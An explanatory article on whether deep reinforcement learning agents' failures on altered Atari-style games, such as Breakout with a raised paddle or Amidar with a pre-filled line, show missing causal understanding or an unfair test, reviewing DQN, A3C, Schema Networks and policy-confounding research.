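# Whether failures of Atari agents on altered games show missing understanding or an unfair test

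## What are the altered-game tests, and what is the disagreement about?

In an altered-game test, researchers train a program on one version of a video game until it scores well. They then change something small, such as the height of a paddle or the position of a wall, and let the program play the changed version with no further training. Most of the games come from the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The programs are deep reinforcement learning agents, which begin by pressing buttons at random and use a neural network to learn which presses raise the score. Many of them play the original version as well as a skilled person but do badly on the altered one. Some researchers conclude that these agents never had any grasp of how the game works. Others answer that the agents practised on a single version, so nobody should expect them to cope with a different one.

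### How an agent learns Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle left and right along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball toward rows of bricks near the top. When the ball hits a brick, the brick disappears and the player earns points. If the ball gets past the paddle, the player loses a life.

An agent is a program that chooses actions in a game and is trained to get a higher score. For Atari games, researchers usually connect it to the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs the old games on an emulated console. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018), the agent typically receives the screen image, 210 by 160 pixels, and sends back a joystick direction with or without a button press. Its reward is the change in the score since the previous step. In a game with a ball and paddle, the agent gets no explicit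 information that there is a ball or that the joystick moves the paddle.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, the Google DeepMind agent that made this line of work famous. DQN shrinks each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the latest four, since a single picture does not show which way the ball is going. A neural network turns the stack into a number, called a Q-value, for each available action. The Q-value is an estimate of all the reward still to come if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with reward at each later step counting for one per cent less than at the step before. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but occasionally takes a random one to discover moves it would otherwise never try.

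Learning consists of correcting these numbers. After an action *a* on screen *s*, the agent has a reward *r* and a new screen *s′*, and training moves the old estimate Q(*s*, *a*) towards the target

$$y = r + 0.99 \, \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Suppose the estimate for "left" was 17, the ball then broke a brick for a reward of 1, and the best estimate on the new screen is also 17. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 17 = 17.83, so the estimate for "left" on the earlier screen goes up a little. Over millions of such corrections, credit for a broken brick spreads from the moment of impact back to when the paddle was moving into place. This produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes.

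DQN trained a separate network on each of 49 games. Each network made 50 million decisions and held each one for four frames, which Machado and colleagues count as 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. All of that play took place in one configuration, meaning one exact version of the game, with its layout, objects, speeds, rules and starting position. Mnih and colleagues then evaluated each network on the unmodified game it had practised, in 30 plays of up to five minutes, varying only the opening moments and an occasional random move. On 29 of the games, DQN scored more than 75 per cent of what a professional games tester scored, which is what "human level" means in the paper's title.

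In Breakout the agent also found the clever strategy of digging a tunnel through the side of the wall and sending the ball up behind the bricks, where it destroyed many of them without any more help from the paddle. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) warn against crediting agents with "a deep understanding of their environments", as people watching this understandably did.

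DQN is a model-free agent. It learns action values directly from play and has no component for predicting the next screen. A model-based agent either learns to predict how the game will respond to each action or is given a simulator, and it plans by testing actions in this model before choosing one.

A causal model is more specific than a good predictor. It represents what causes what in the game, so its predictions stay correct even after someone changes part of the game. A program could predict ordinary Breakout very well from the regularity that the ball bounces back near the bottom of the screen. A program with a causal model would represent the paddle as the cause of the bounce. The two programs make the same predictions as long as the paddle stays at the bottom and the ball hits it.

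### What the tests change

An altered game differs from the game the agent trained on in a known and usually small way. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) built a set of altered Breakout games, including one with a raised paddle and one with a wall across the middle of the screen. The raised-paddle experiment is the one most closely tied to the dispute. Other researchers use variants supplied by the manufacturer. Many Atari cartridges had several modes and difficulty levels, which the player chose with switches on the console, and Machado and colleagues added these settings to the Arcade Learning Environment in 2018 so that agents could play them.

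Other tests leave the rules alone and place the agent in an odd situation. Witty and colleagues rebuilt Amidar, in which the player earns points by travelling along every line of a grid, and started the agent on a board where one line segment was already filled in. This is an unreachable state, meaning a valid position that no sequence of play from the usual start can produce. Researchers still run similar tests. *JAXtari* (2026) offers a fast, easily modified version of the Atari test bed with a set of ready-made changes. Its developers used these changes to test agents that had learned only the unmodified games.

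All of these tests are zero-shot. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define this to mean that the agent gets no data from the test version beforehand and no further training in it. An agent that recovers after another hour of practice has therefore still failed the test, though it may be a quick learner.

### The missing-model claim

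Someone who watches Breakout for a few seconds notices that the paddle makes the ball bounce. They can then predict, without further practice, that the ball will bounce higher up if the paddle is raised. An agent that represented the bounce in the same way should be able to do this too. Vicarious, the company where Kansky and colleagues worked, made this argument for a general audience in its blog post *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), which says that an agent with a conceptual grasp of cause and effect "should have no trouble adapting to these new aspects of the game". On this argument, an agent that does have trouble lacked that grasp and got its high score another way. Vicarious suggested that it had learned a mapping from patterns of pixels to joystick moves.

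The strength of this argument depends on the change. If the screen were filled with random dots, the agent's failure would prove little. Kansky and colleagues therefore moved objects around but, by their description, kept the way objects move and the sources of reward the same. Witty and colleagues add that such changes are not chosen to fool the network, unlike adversarial attacks, in which an attacker searches for the change to the image that does the most damage. Their filled-in segment even leaves the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. The missing-model claim is therefore strongest for changes that preserve everything a player would need to understand and make the game no harder. If an agent fails after such a change, it is hard to see what its understanding could have consisted of.

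Critics can also point to the field's own ambition, since a raised paddle looks like the kind of new situation that agents were meant to handle. On the first page of the DQN paper, Mnih and colleagues wrote that agents facing tasks of real-world complexity must form efficient representations of their environment and use them to "generalize past experience to new situations".

That sentence can also be read more narrowly, in a way that fits the rest of the paper better. Kirk and colleagues note that in classical reinforcement learning "generalisation" meant coping with new states of the same environment. Even ordinary Breakout produces far more combinations of ball, paddle and surviving bricks than an agent can ever visit, so the agent has to apply what it learned on one screen to others that resemble it. Mnih and colleagues' evidence of generalization was of this kind. They fed the network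 screens from a person's play of Space Invaders and found that its internal representations of them were organized much like those of screens from its own play of the same game. So the sentence states an aim that altered games can fairly test, but the DQN paper did not report that its agents would cope with a change to the game.

### The unfair-test reply

The reply starts from the fact that training can equally reward two policies that behave differently once the game is altered. For example, a ball might be 60 rows above the paddle's usual height and move two rows down and one column right each frame. It will reach the paddle's height in 30 frames, 30 columns to the right. One policy calculates the landing place from the paddle's height on the screen, while another uses the usual height as a built-in constant. In training, both always steer to the same column and earn the same score. If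 the paddle is raised by 20 rows, the ball reaches its height after 20 frames, 20 columns to the right. The policy with the built-in constant still steers to the old landing place, 10 columns too far, and misses because the paddle is only 16 columns wide.

An agent that treats the height of the paddle in Breakout as a constant has learned a good solution to the only task it was trained on, and the experimenter has then tested it on a different one. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summed up the general principle in the Alignment Newsletter as "Diversity is all you need". If a feature of the task takes only one value throughout training, the network can specialize to that value. For the network to cope with new values, the feature has to vary a lot during training. Shah was discussing agents in a different set of games, and he called the principle a first-order effect rather than a literal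 truth, but it should apply to the paddle's height in Breakout, which never changes during training.

The Atari training setup is unusual compared with other parts of machine learning. A program that classifies photographs also has to handle pictures it has never seen, but it trains on thousands or millions of different pictures from the same source. The Atari agent had 38 days of play in one configuration. In the original emulator, the game also started from the same state every time and responded identically to identical moves. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore score highly by memorizing a sequence of joystick moves and ignoring the screen, so a high score in this setup did not require much understanding.

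Witty and colleagues would not accept that this invalidates the test. They define generalization as a capability of the trained agent itself, regardless of the data it encountered. By that definition, it doesn't matter whether the agent had a fair chance to learn about raised paddles. Fairness matters much more for judging a learning method than for predicting what a particular network will do when the paddle has moved.

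### Three questions that tend to merge

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one.

Whether an agent generalizes is a question about its behaviour, and an experimenter can answer it by counting points if they specify which changes to the game count. Kirk and colleagues stress that generalization is underspecified without further assumptions. An agent may cope with new colours but fail on new layouts, and no single quantity covers both.

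Whether the agent holds a causal model is a question about what is inside it, and its behaviour is only indirect evidence. A policy that always keeps the paddle underneath the ball would cope with a raised paddle, as long as the paddle moves fast enough, yet it represents nothing about what causes a bounce. An agent might also represent the bounce correctly but fail the test because the layers that process the picture find the paddle only in the rows where it has always been. Adaptation and causal knowledge are still connected. *General agents contain world models*, a theoretical paper, concludes that adapting to changed environments requires knowledge of causal relations that pursuing new goals in the same environment does not. Success across a wide range of changes is therefore much better evidence of a causal model than success with one raised paddle.

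The label "model-free" adds to the confusion. Vicarious explained it by saying that "the agent does not develop a predictive causal model of the world". Mnih and colleagues use it to describe the algorithm, which solves the task "without explicitly estimating the reward and transition dynamics". We can't tell from the name of the training method whether a network trained this way has formed some internal picture of its world, so that has to be investigated. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites reports that some have, such as agents trained to navigate that formed map-like representations.

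Kansky and colleagues doubted that the same learning method could produce a causal model under different training. They described model-free deep reinforcement learning as "inherently hindered" because it makes no assumptions about the structure of the domain, such as that the world consists of objects. A single agent trained on one configuration is weak evidence either way. The obvious experiment is to keep the algorithm and vary the game during training, for instance with levels that a program generates from random seeds, as in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

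The two positions are compatible because they answer different questions. A Breakout agent may not represent the paddle as the cause of the bounce, in which case critics are right that it lacks a model of the game. Defenders may also be right that the agent failed because of its training, since the same algorithm might have produced an agent that copes if the paddle had appeared at a different height in every training game. Both can be true of the same agent, because training that doesn't require a network to represent the paddle's role may well not produce that representation. The positions conflict only when critics generalize from one trained agent to everything that deep reinforcement learning could ever learn, or when defenders treat an explanation of the failure as evidence that the agent understood the game.

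## What did the Breakout experiment with a moved paddle show?

Kansky and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on plain Breakout, then raised the paddle by a few pixels and tested them without further training. A3C, a model-free successor to DQN, averaged 0.60 points per game. A Schema Network, their own agent, which learns cause-and-effect rules, averaged 41.42. Critics of deep reinforcement learning soon used this gap as evidence that such agents do not understand the games they play. The strength of that evidence depends on what information each agent had and how long it trained.

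### The altered games

The experiment used Vicarious's own version of Breakout, which was easy to modify, rather than the Atari cartridge. According to the documentation for Vicarious's Breakout games, *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*, the player gains points when the ball hits a brick and loses points when it falls below the paddle. A bad player can therefore finish with a negative score.

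Four of the altered games have a new layout, but objects move as they did in training:

- In offset paddle, the paddle is a few pixels higher.
- In middle wall, the ball bounces off a wall in the middle of the screen, so the player has to aim around it to reach the bricks.
- In random target, a group of bricks disappears when the ball hits it and reappears in a random place, so the player has to keep aiming at a new spot.
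- In juggling, there are three balls and no bricks. The best possible score is zero, for never dropping a ball.

Each game requires a different policy, but Kansky and colleagues reasoned that an agent with a correct model of how the ball, paddle and bricks behave could in theory play all of them perfectly by planning.

The tests do not cover changes to that behaviour. In an earlier draft submitted for anonymous review, Kansky and colleagues mention another version, with moving obstacles, that required more training because objects moved in new ways. The published paper leaves that version out.

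### How the two agents work

A3C is short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic. Several copies of the agent play separate copies of the game and together train one neural network, which turns the screen image into a choice of action.

A Schema Network needs a separate vision system to pick out the objects from the image. In these experiments, it received every pixel of every object as an item with one of 53 labels: 21 for parts of a brick, 30 for parts of the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball.

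From this input it learns small rules called schemas. Each schema lists a few conditions and predicts one thing that will be true at the next moment if they all hold. For example, a schema might predict that the paddle will move left if the player presses left and the space beside it is empty. Several schemas can predict the same event, since a ball can bounce off a wall, a brick or the paddle. The network predicts the event if at least one of them applies:

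$$\hat{y} = \bigvee_{k=1}^{L} \; \bigwedge_{j \in S_k} x_j$$

Each $x_j$ is a yes-or-no fact about a pixel, its neighbours or the joystick, and $S_k$ is the set of facts that schema $k$ requires. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". If no schema predicts a change, the object stays where it is.

Learning means finding schemas that make few mistakes and have few conditions. In the notation above, the aim is to minimize

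$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{n=1}^{D} |y_n - \hat{y}_n| \; + \; C\sum_{k=1}^{L} |S_k|,$$

where $D$ is the number of observations, $y_n$ is what happened, $\hat{y}_n$ is the prediction, and $C$ is the penalty for each condition. Finding the best solution is impractical except in very small games, so the program adds schemas one at a time. It picks an event that its current schemas miss and looks for a new schema that predicts this event, and as many others as possible, without a single false alarm in the data. It then removes as many conditions as it can.

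The agent chooses its moves by running the schemas forward to find rewards that might be within reach, picking the one that would come soonest, and working backwards from it. In Breakout, scoring a point requires the ball to touch a brick, so the ball must be travelling towards the brick a moment earlier. For that, it must bounce off the right part of the paddle, and the agent continues back to the joystick moves that bring the paddle there. If it can't complete the chain, it tries another reward. It uses the same procedure to avoid losing points.

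This design makes a raised paddle easy to handle. The schemas describe where things are relative to each other, and none of the 53 labels gives a height on the screen. Once the agent has learned at one height that the ball bounces when the paddle is directly beneath it, the rule applies at every height. A Schema Network therefore cannot learn a policy that depends on the paddle being at its usual height. Kansky and colleagues would say they intended this, since they think an agent needs such assumptions about the structure of the game. But part of the ability the test measures then came from the designers rather than from practice.

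It is less certain that the schemas represent causes. The learning procedure searches for conditions that reliably precede an event, and a condition can do that without causing it. Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020) extended the design in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and found that some learned schemas could depend on a joystick action that had no effect on the event, because the action and the event had happened together in training. They wrote a planning procedure that works around such schemas.

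Gorodetskiy and colleagues' agent nevertheless earned a similar average score when they added a second ball to Breakout without retraining the agent. This gives some independent support to the claim that such agents transfer to altered games. However, they compared their agent with DQN only on how fast each learned the ordinary game, so they did not repeat the comparison on altered games.

### The scores

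Kansky and colleagues report these average scores per game, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| Game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object channels | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | not given | not given | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
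| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

The Schema Networks did better in every altered game. They had trained on a smaller version called Mini Breakout, so even the standard game was new to them. They scored no worse with the raised paddle than with the normal one, which suggests that the change does not make the game harder for a player who knows how the ball bounces.

As a control, Kansky and colleagues gave some A3C agents 34 extra input channels with object information alongside the image. Without this control, a critic could attribute the whole gap to the labels that the Schema Networks received. Four channels marked the kind of shape each pixel belonged to, and 30 marked the parts of the paddle. The researchers left out the parts of other objects, which an agent does not need to predict the score, and argued that the omission could only help A3C.

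With these channels, A3C's average rose from 0.60 to 11.10 in offset paddle and from −39.35 to −17.52 in juggling, but barely changed in middle wall and random target. The labels may have helped the agent catch the ball but not aim it, though the spreads are too large to be sure. In its blog post, Vicarious called the effect on generalization "only a minor improvement". The paper is more positive and suggests that object information can improve training efficiency and generalization in agents like A3C.

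The control gave A3C similar information in a different form. The control's channels were still grids of pixels in fixed screen positions, so A3C had to learn from experience that a bounce works the same way at every height, and its training did not include that experience.

Kansky and colleagues also tested whether practice on an altered game would help. They used Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C designed to carry skills between tasks. After 100,000 frames of ordinary Breakout, these agents trained for another 45,000 frames on the middle wall version. They took considerable time to learn it, while the Schema Networks played it well from the start.

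### The test with good and bad bricks

Kansky and colleagues designed another experiment, half negative bricks, to test more directly whether the agents had learned what causes rewards. In the training game, hitting bricks of six colours earned the agent a point, and hitting bricks of two colours lost it a point. The bad bricks appeared in random positions, so an agent could predict the reward from a brick's colour but not from its place on the screen. For the test, they put all the good bricks on one half of the screen and all the bad ones on the other. An agent that had learned the effect of colour should aim for the good half whenever it can, while one that had only learned to hit bricks would have no reason to prefer either side.

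The objection that the test is unfair to A3C is much weaker here than it is for the raised paddle. Every colour appeared in training, and the arrangement of the bricks varied, so A3C had the experience it needed to separate colour from position.

Schema Networks scored 5.77 ± 4.30, against 1.55 ± 6.41 for A3C with object channels and −3.80 ± 7.55 for A3C with the image alone. Kansky and colleagues concluded that A3C had no preference for either half. The scores are in the order they predicted, but Schema Networks led A3C with object channels by only 4.22 points, less than either agent's standard deviation.

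In the review draft, Kansky and colleagues reported 5.95 ± 5.53 for A3C with the image alone, close to the Schema Networks' 6.34 ± 4.53, while A3C with object channels scored −1.75 ± 6.93. They changed the Schema Networks' training between the two versions, but in both they describe A3C's training as 200,000 frames of the same game. They don't explain why the image-only score fell by almost ten points. The experiment was well designed to separate colour from position, but such an unstable result is weak evidence.

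### How strong is the evidence against A3C?

The main table has no score for A3C on the game it trained on. Kansky and colleagues left it out because they were measuring play on unseen games, but without it we can't tell how far A3C's score fell. A score of 11.10 would be a large drop from 40 but not from 15. Vicarious's post gives no figure either, but it says the company's A3C agent achieved "expert scores" on the original game, so the drop was probably large.

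A3C also had little practice. It trained for 200,000 frames, whereas DQN had 200 million frames of each Atari game. Even if A3C chose a new action on every frame, DQN made 250 times as many decisions. Vicarious's game may well be easier to learn than the original, but Kansky and colleagues note that A3C did not learn reliably even on Mini Breakout, where they plotted only the best of five attempts. An agent that has only partly learned a game may fail on an altered version for that reason alone. The Schema Networks had 100,000 frames, so the experiment does suggest that they need less data.

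For the main table, Kansky and colleagues averaged the best two of five training runs for A3C and all five for the Schema Networks. This favours A3C, but two runs are too few to show much about how the results vary. In the raised-paddle games, A3C averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 20.05, so it must have scored well above zero in some games and far below it in others. One trained agent may have coped while the other failed, or both may have been erratic. Kansky and colleagues point out that the Schema Networks beat the best A3C average by more than one standard deviation in every altered game. In juggling, the gap of 17.41 exceeds A3C's standard deviation of 17.39 by only 0.02.

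Finally, the training game contained no randomness. Vicarious chose this to make learning easier for its algorithm, which cannot handle identical situations with different outcomes. The post argues that randomness didn't matter for these tests, because researchers had added it to Atari games to stop agents from memorizing moves, and Schema Networks do not memorize. That is a reasonable defence of the Schema Networks' scores, but it doesn't address A3C, which could have done well in training by memorizing moves that stopped working once the layout changed. A less predictable training game might have produced a more robust agent.

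### A second game

In an August 2017 blog post, Vicarious published another comparison, on Space Invaders, this time including A3C's score on the training game. In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at aliens and shelters from their bullets behind bunkers. Vicarious again wrote its own version, with a maximum score of 50. For this game, the Schema Network planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of moves in the learned model and adds up the rewards.

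| Game | A3C | Schema Networks | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 44.2 ± 11.60 | 46.5 ± 5.98 | −8.65 ± 12.21 |
| Single alien | 6.94 ± 6.52 | 9.7 ± 4.21 | 7.45 ± 6.49 |
| Double alien | 6.06 ± 9.68 | 10.7 ± 3.35 | 0.58 ± 13.17 |
| Bunkers 3% higher | 34.5 ± 17.64 | 45.4 ± 8.78 | −9.19 ± 12.77 |

With higher bunkers, A3C's average score fell by about ten points, but it still played far better than an agent pressing buttons at random, keeping 83 per cent of its lead. This result does not fit the post's closing claim that seemingly minor changes leave such agents "confused and unable to recover".

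The single-alien test barely separates good players from bad ones, because random play scored nearly as well as the Schema Network. A3C scored slightly less than random play in that test. The two-alien version separates players better, and A3C scored about five points more than random play and about five points less than the Schema Network.

### From Breakout to deep learning in general

Both sides of the later dispute appear within a few lines of the Breakout paper. Kansky and colleagues write that A3C's failure "comes as no surprise" because the policy it learned for standard Breakout no longer applies in the altered games, which is close to the unfair-test reply. They then make the missing-model claim, that A3C has not learned that its actions control the paddle and that the paddle controls the ball. The scores support the first statement better than the second, because a policy can stop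 working for many reasons and Kansky and colleagues did not look inside the network to see what it represented.

Vicarious goes further in its blog post, saying that behaviour people take for intelligence in deep reinforcement learning agents is "simply stimulus-response mappings that rely on brittle cues". A3C does turn images into joystick moves, but the network could do this in several steps, for instance by first locating the ball and the paddle, and a low score on an altered game doesn't rule that out. The claim also covers all deep reinforcement learning, while the post's scores come from one algorithm in home-made versions of two games.

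Marcus (2018), a psychologist at New York University, used the Breakout result in a broader argument about neural networks. His critique, *Deep Learning*, lists ten problems with the technique, including that what a network learns transfers poorly to new situations. He objected to the claim in a widely shared video that DeepMind's Breakout agent "realizes" that digging a tunnel is the best way to win. He argued that the agent does not understand what a tunnel or a wall is and "has just learned specific contingencies for particular scenarios". He cited A3C's failures with the raised paddle and the middle wall as evidence. He called the video's description an overattribution, psychologists' term for reading too much into an animal's behaviour.

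The experiment is a good reason to be careful with words like "realizes", but it is weaker support for Marcus's statement about what the agent in the video had learned. That agent was DeepMind's original system, trained on the Atari game, while Kansky and colleagues tested A3C after a short training run on Vicarious's version. Marcus explains that A3C is a later algorithm, but he doesn't mention the short training, the large spreads or the missing score for the standard game. He notes in a footnote that Schema Networks apparently lack the generality of DeepMind's system, which learned many games with the same settings.

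Marcus already had reason to expect such failures. In 1997 he trained small neural networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even ones. The networks could repeat some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on all odd numbers, such as answering 14 when given 15. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last digit never varied in training, just as the paddle's height never varied when the agents trained on Breakout. Marcus concludes that neural networks cannot generalize outside the range of their training examples and that the field also needs other methods.

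A defender of deep reinforcement learning can accept all of these results and still blame the narrow training. The two sides disagree about whether more varied training would solve the problem or only change where the agents fail. Marcus himself says that adding more varied examples can widen the range, and that this works better for two-dimensional images than for language. Breakout is a game of two-dimensional images, so on his account A3C might have coped if the paddle's height had varied in training.

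The critics who answered Marcus in January 2018 did not address this point, at least in the replies collected in Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich came closest when he objected that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings", which contradicts the idea that a network only ties stimuli to responses. But his example was machine translation, which doesn't show whether A3C represents a paddle. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, agreed with Dietterich and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with the right answers attached. That objection doesn't apply to Breakout, because A3C learned from rewards.

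Some Reddit users complained that Marcus had ignored recent advances, including methods that learn from few examples or none. None of the replies that Synced quotes mentions Breakout or Kansky and colleagues' scores, or raises the objection most relevant to Marcus's example, that A3C had trained for only 200,000 frames, with the paddle always at the same height.

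## Does it matter what was changed in the game?

Raising the paddle in Breakout keeps the rules but puts the player in positions that never occur in ordinary play. A less demanding test leaves the game unchanged but has a person play the first minute before the agent takes over. Making the cars in a traffic game speed up and slow down is more demanding than either. The objection that the test is unfair is convincing when the cars move differently, because the agent's practised way of crossing the road may no longer work. It is much weaker when the agent only takes over an ordinary game from someone else.

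### Five kinds of change

The table sorts alterations by how much the agent must adapt, with the mildest at the top. "Old strategy" means the general way of playing a spectator would describe, such as following unfilled lines in Amidar while avoiding enemies. A memorized list of joystick moves would usually fail under much milder alterations.

| What changes | Example | Does the old strategy still work? |
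|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the game, but the situation is unusual | The agent takes over a game that a person has begun | Yes |
| The situation is unreachable, but the rules are the same | One line in Amidar is already filled at the start | Yes, sometimes with small adjustments |
| Appearance | The bricks in Breakout have a different colour | Yes, unless the change hides something the player needs to see |
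| Dynamics, meaning how things move and interact | Cars vary their speed | In outline, but the timing may be wrong |
| Reward | Hitting a brick costs a point | No |

The raised paddle belongs in the second row. Many real tests mix several kinds of change, which makes a failure harder to interpret.

### Taking over an ordinary game

Witty and colleagues used Intervenidar, their rebuilt version of Amidar, to test both reachable and unreachable situations. Five enemies patrol the grid, and the game ends when the player touches one. Every game starts the same way, and the enemies follow a fixed timetable. The agents were improved versions of DQN, and their scores levelled off after about 50 million actions.

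Witty and colleagues sort game states by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are the ones the agent meets when it plays its own way from the usual start. Off-policy states are the ones it would reach only by playing differently. Unreachable states, such as the board with one line already filled, are the ones that no way of playing from the usual start can reach. Most published scores cover only on-policy states. They call success in those states "repetition", the weakest kind of generalization. Success in off-policy states is "interpolation", and success in unreachable states is "extrapolation".

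Their definition of success has two conditions. For a state $s$ on the agent's usual path, they are

$$|\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad \text{and} \quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta.$$

Here $\hat{v}(s)$ is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come, $v_\pi(s)$ is the reward it then collects on average, and $v^*(s)$ is what a perfect player would collect. The tolerances $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small, so the agent must play almost perfectly and also predict its own results accurately. In off-policy and unreachable states, both conditions must hold for every action the agent could take next. Nobody knows $v^*$ for Amidar, so the researchers compared agents with one another.

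They produced off-policy states in three ways:

- For human starts, four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over at set points between 100 and 900 steps into a game.
- For agent swaps, the agent took over from another trained agent.
- For random actions, the agent played its own game but had to make 10 or 20 random moves before continuing.

In these tests the agent overestimated its future reward. In ordinary play its errors were small, and it guessed too low about as often as too high. A low score alone can be misleading, because few unfilled lines remain late in a game and any player would earn less from there. A good agent would also expect to earn less, so it is useful to compare the reward it predicted with the reward it collected.

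A low score after a takeover could also mean that the previous player left a hopeless position. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, checked for this with simulated walking robots. They saved positions from the best runs of trained agents and let other agents continue from there. Some agents were trained with PPO, a model-free algorithm that learns only from the play of its current policy. When PPO agents continued from their own positions, a humanoid robot fell in 3.9 per cent of cases. When other PPO agents took over from the same kind of position, it fell in 81.6 per cent. The positions were clearly manageable, and the robot and the floor were the same in both cases.

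Lan and colleagues suggest that such agents may not understand how the robot moves and may have memorized actions for a limited set of situations. Their other results give some support to the unfair-test reply. With a four-legged robot, which is easier to balance, PPO agents failed in only 3.5 per cent of takeovers. With the humanoid, agents trained with another algorithm, soft actor-critic, failed in 38.0 per cent of takeovers. That rate fell to 5.8 per cent, with no increase in total practice, when the researchers started some training runs from positions the agent had been in earlier.

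In Breakout, agents coped much better with unusual launch angles than with tasks that required aiming. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, tested two PPO agents in a rewritten version of the game that lets researchers edit any position. The agents handled balls launched at angles they may never have met in training. The longer-trained agent cleared the level at least once from every angle except horizontal, where the ball bounces sideways forever. But when a single brick was left, the typical time to hit it ranged from about 20 steps to 400, with no obvious pattern. When one brick blocked an otherwise finished tunnel, the agents kept sending the ball to the same part of the screen, wherever the tunnel was. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in a later paper also called *TOYBOX*, reported similar results for angles and tunnels. Marcus objected to saying that an agent "realizes"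 the value of a tunnel, and these results support his objection better than the A3C scores do, although the agents were not DeepMind's. Foley and colleagues suggest that an agent may only have learned to keep the ball in play, without aiming.

### How an agent's habits create shortcuts

Agents fail even in situations that belong to the game they practised. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) explain in *Bad Habits* how this can happen, and call the mechanism policy confounding. As an agent improves, it settles into a routine. Because it always plays the same way, things that have no necessary connection in the game always occur together. The agent can then use one as a sign of the other, and this shortcut works until something pushes the agent off its routine.

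Their main example is a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, and it must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It gains 1 point for the right goal, loses 1 for the wrong goal and loses 0.1 for every step. Early in training the agent wanders, so it has to remember the signal to know which goal to choose. Later it always takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one, so it can forget the signal and still tell from its location which goal is right.

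The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one route to the other. PPO agents that had learned the maze could no longer choose the right goal. The ice is new, but an agent could have reached the same situation in the original maze by walking the same path. The researchers also swapped the signal in the agent's stored observations and compared the actions it would choose. Over much of the maze, the swap came to make little difference, which confirmed that the agent was ignoring the signal.

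The formal definition compares what an agent observes with what would happen if someone intervened. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the situation that the agent uses, which in the trained maze agent is only its location. The policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some situation and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a),$$

or if the same inequality holds for the prediction of what comes next. The left side is the reward that follows when the agent gets to this location by its own routine. On the right, "do" means that an experimenter puts the agent there, whatever the signal was. An agent that walks to the green goal by its own routine always gains 1 point. An agent that someone places there gains or loses a point, depending on the signal.

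This is a specific way an agent can lack a causal model of an unchanged game, so it supports the missing-model claim. It also complicates the unfair-test reply that the training setup never required the agent to generalize. Early training in the maze did require the agent to remember the signal, and the agent later narrowed its own experience by repeating the same routes.

More varied experience can prevent the problem. DQN stores its recent moves in a memory and learns from random samples of them, so it keeps learning from the results of older policies. With room for 100,000 moves, DQN handled the icy maze as well as the original. With room for only 10,000, its results on the ice got worse as it trained. PPO agents stopped getting worse when the researchers replaced 20 per cent of their actions with random ones, although this was not enough in another maze.

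A follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), showed that a detail of the learning rule matters too. In its example, an agent must fetch a key and then walk right along a corridor to open a door. If the agent chooses the best action 90 per cent of the time, it has the key in about 99.9 per cent of the cases when it stands next to the door, so it could learn to move right there without checking for the key. Moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. If training multiplies each update by these values, every success strengthens the habit, and the rare failure produces no correction because its value is zero.

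Many algorithms instead use the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of being in that place:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(\Phi(s)).$$

The agent already expected the usual success, so that now counts for only 0.006, while the rare case of moving right without the key counts for −0.994 and gets a strong correction. PPO agents trained this way did well both in the original tasks and when Suau forced them off their routines. But most versions of PPO also rescale the advantages in each batch of data, which removed the benefit in his tests. He thinks this may be why PPO failed in the earlier study.

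Both papers use the same three tiny mazes, designed to bring out policy confounding, so their results don't show how much of the failure on Atari games it causes. In the mazes, a large memory protected DQN from this, but the agents that did badly in Amidar were also a kind of DQN. One possible reason is that Amidar takes tens of millions of moves to learn. If the memory holds only recent play, it may eventually contain little except the agent's routine.

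### Situations that ordinary play cannot produce

Witty and colleagues created unreachable states by changing the board before the game began, without changing the rules. They added a line, filled one to four lines, removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy further along its path, or started the player in a random place.

The agent did worst with filled lines and random starting positions. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before the agent had covered a single line. In the researchers' main illustration, filling just one line cut the agent's reward to roughly a tenth.

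The filled line is especially hard to dismiss as an unfair test. The enemies follow a fixed schedule whatever the player does, so the agent's usual route was still safe. A program that ignored the screen and repeated the agent's usual moves would have lost only the reward for the lines already filled. The agent was therefore reacting to the screen, not just replaying memorized moves, and the extra filled line made it react badly.

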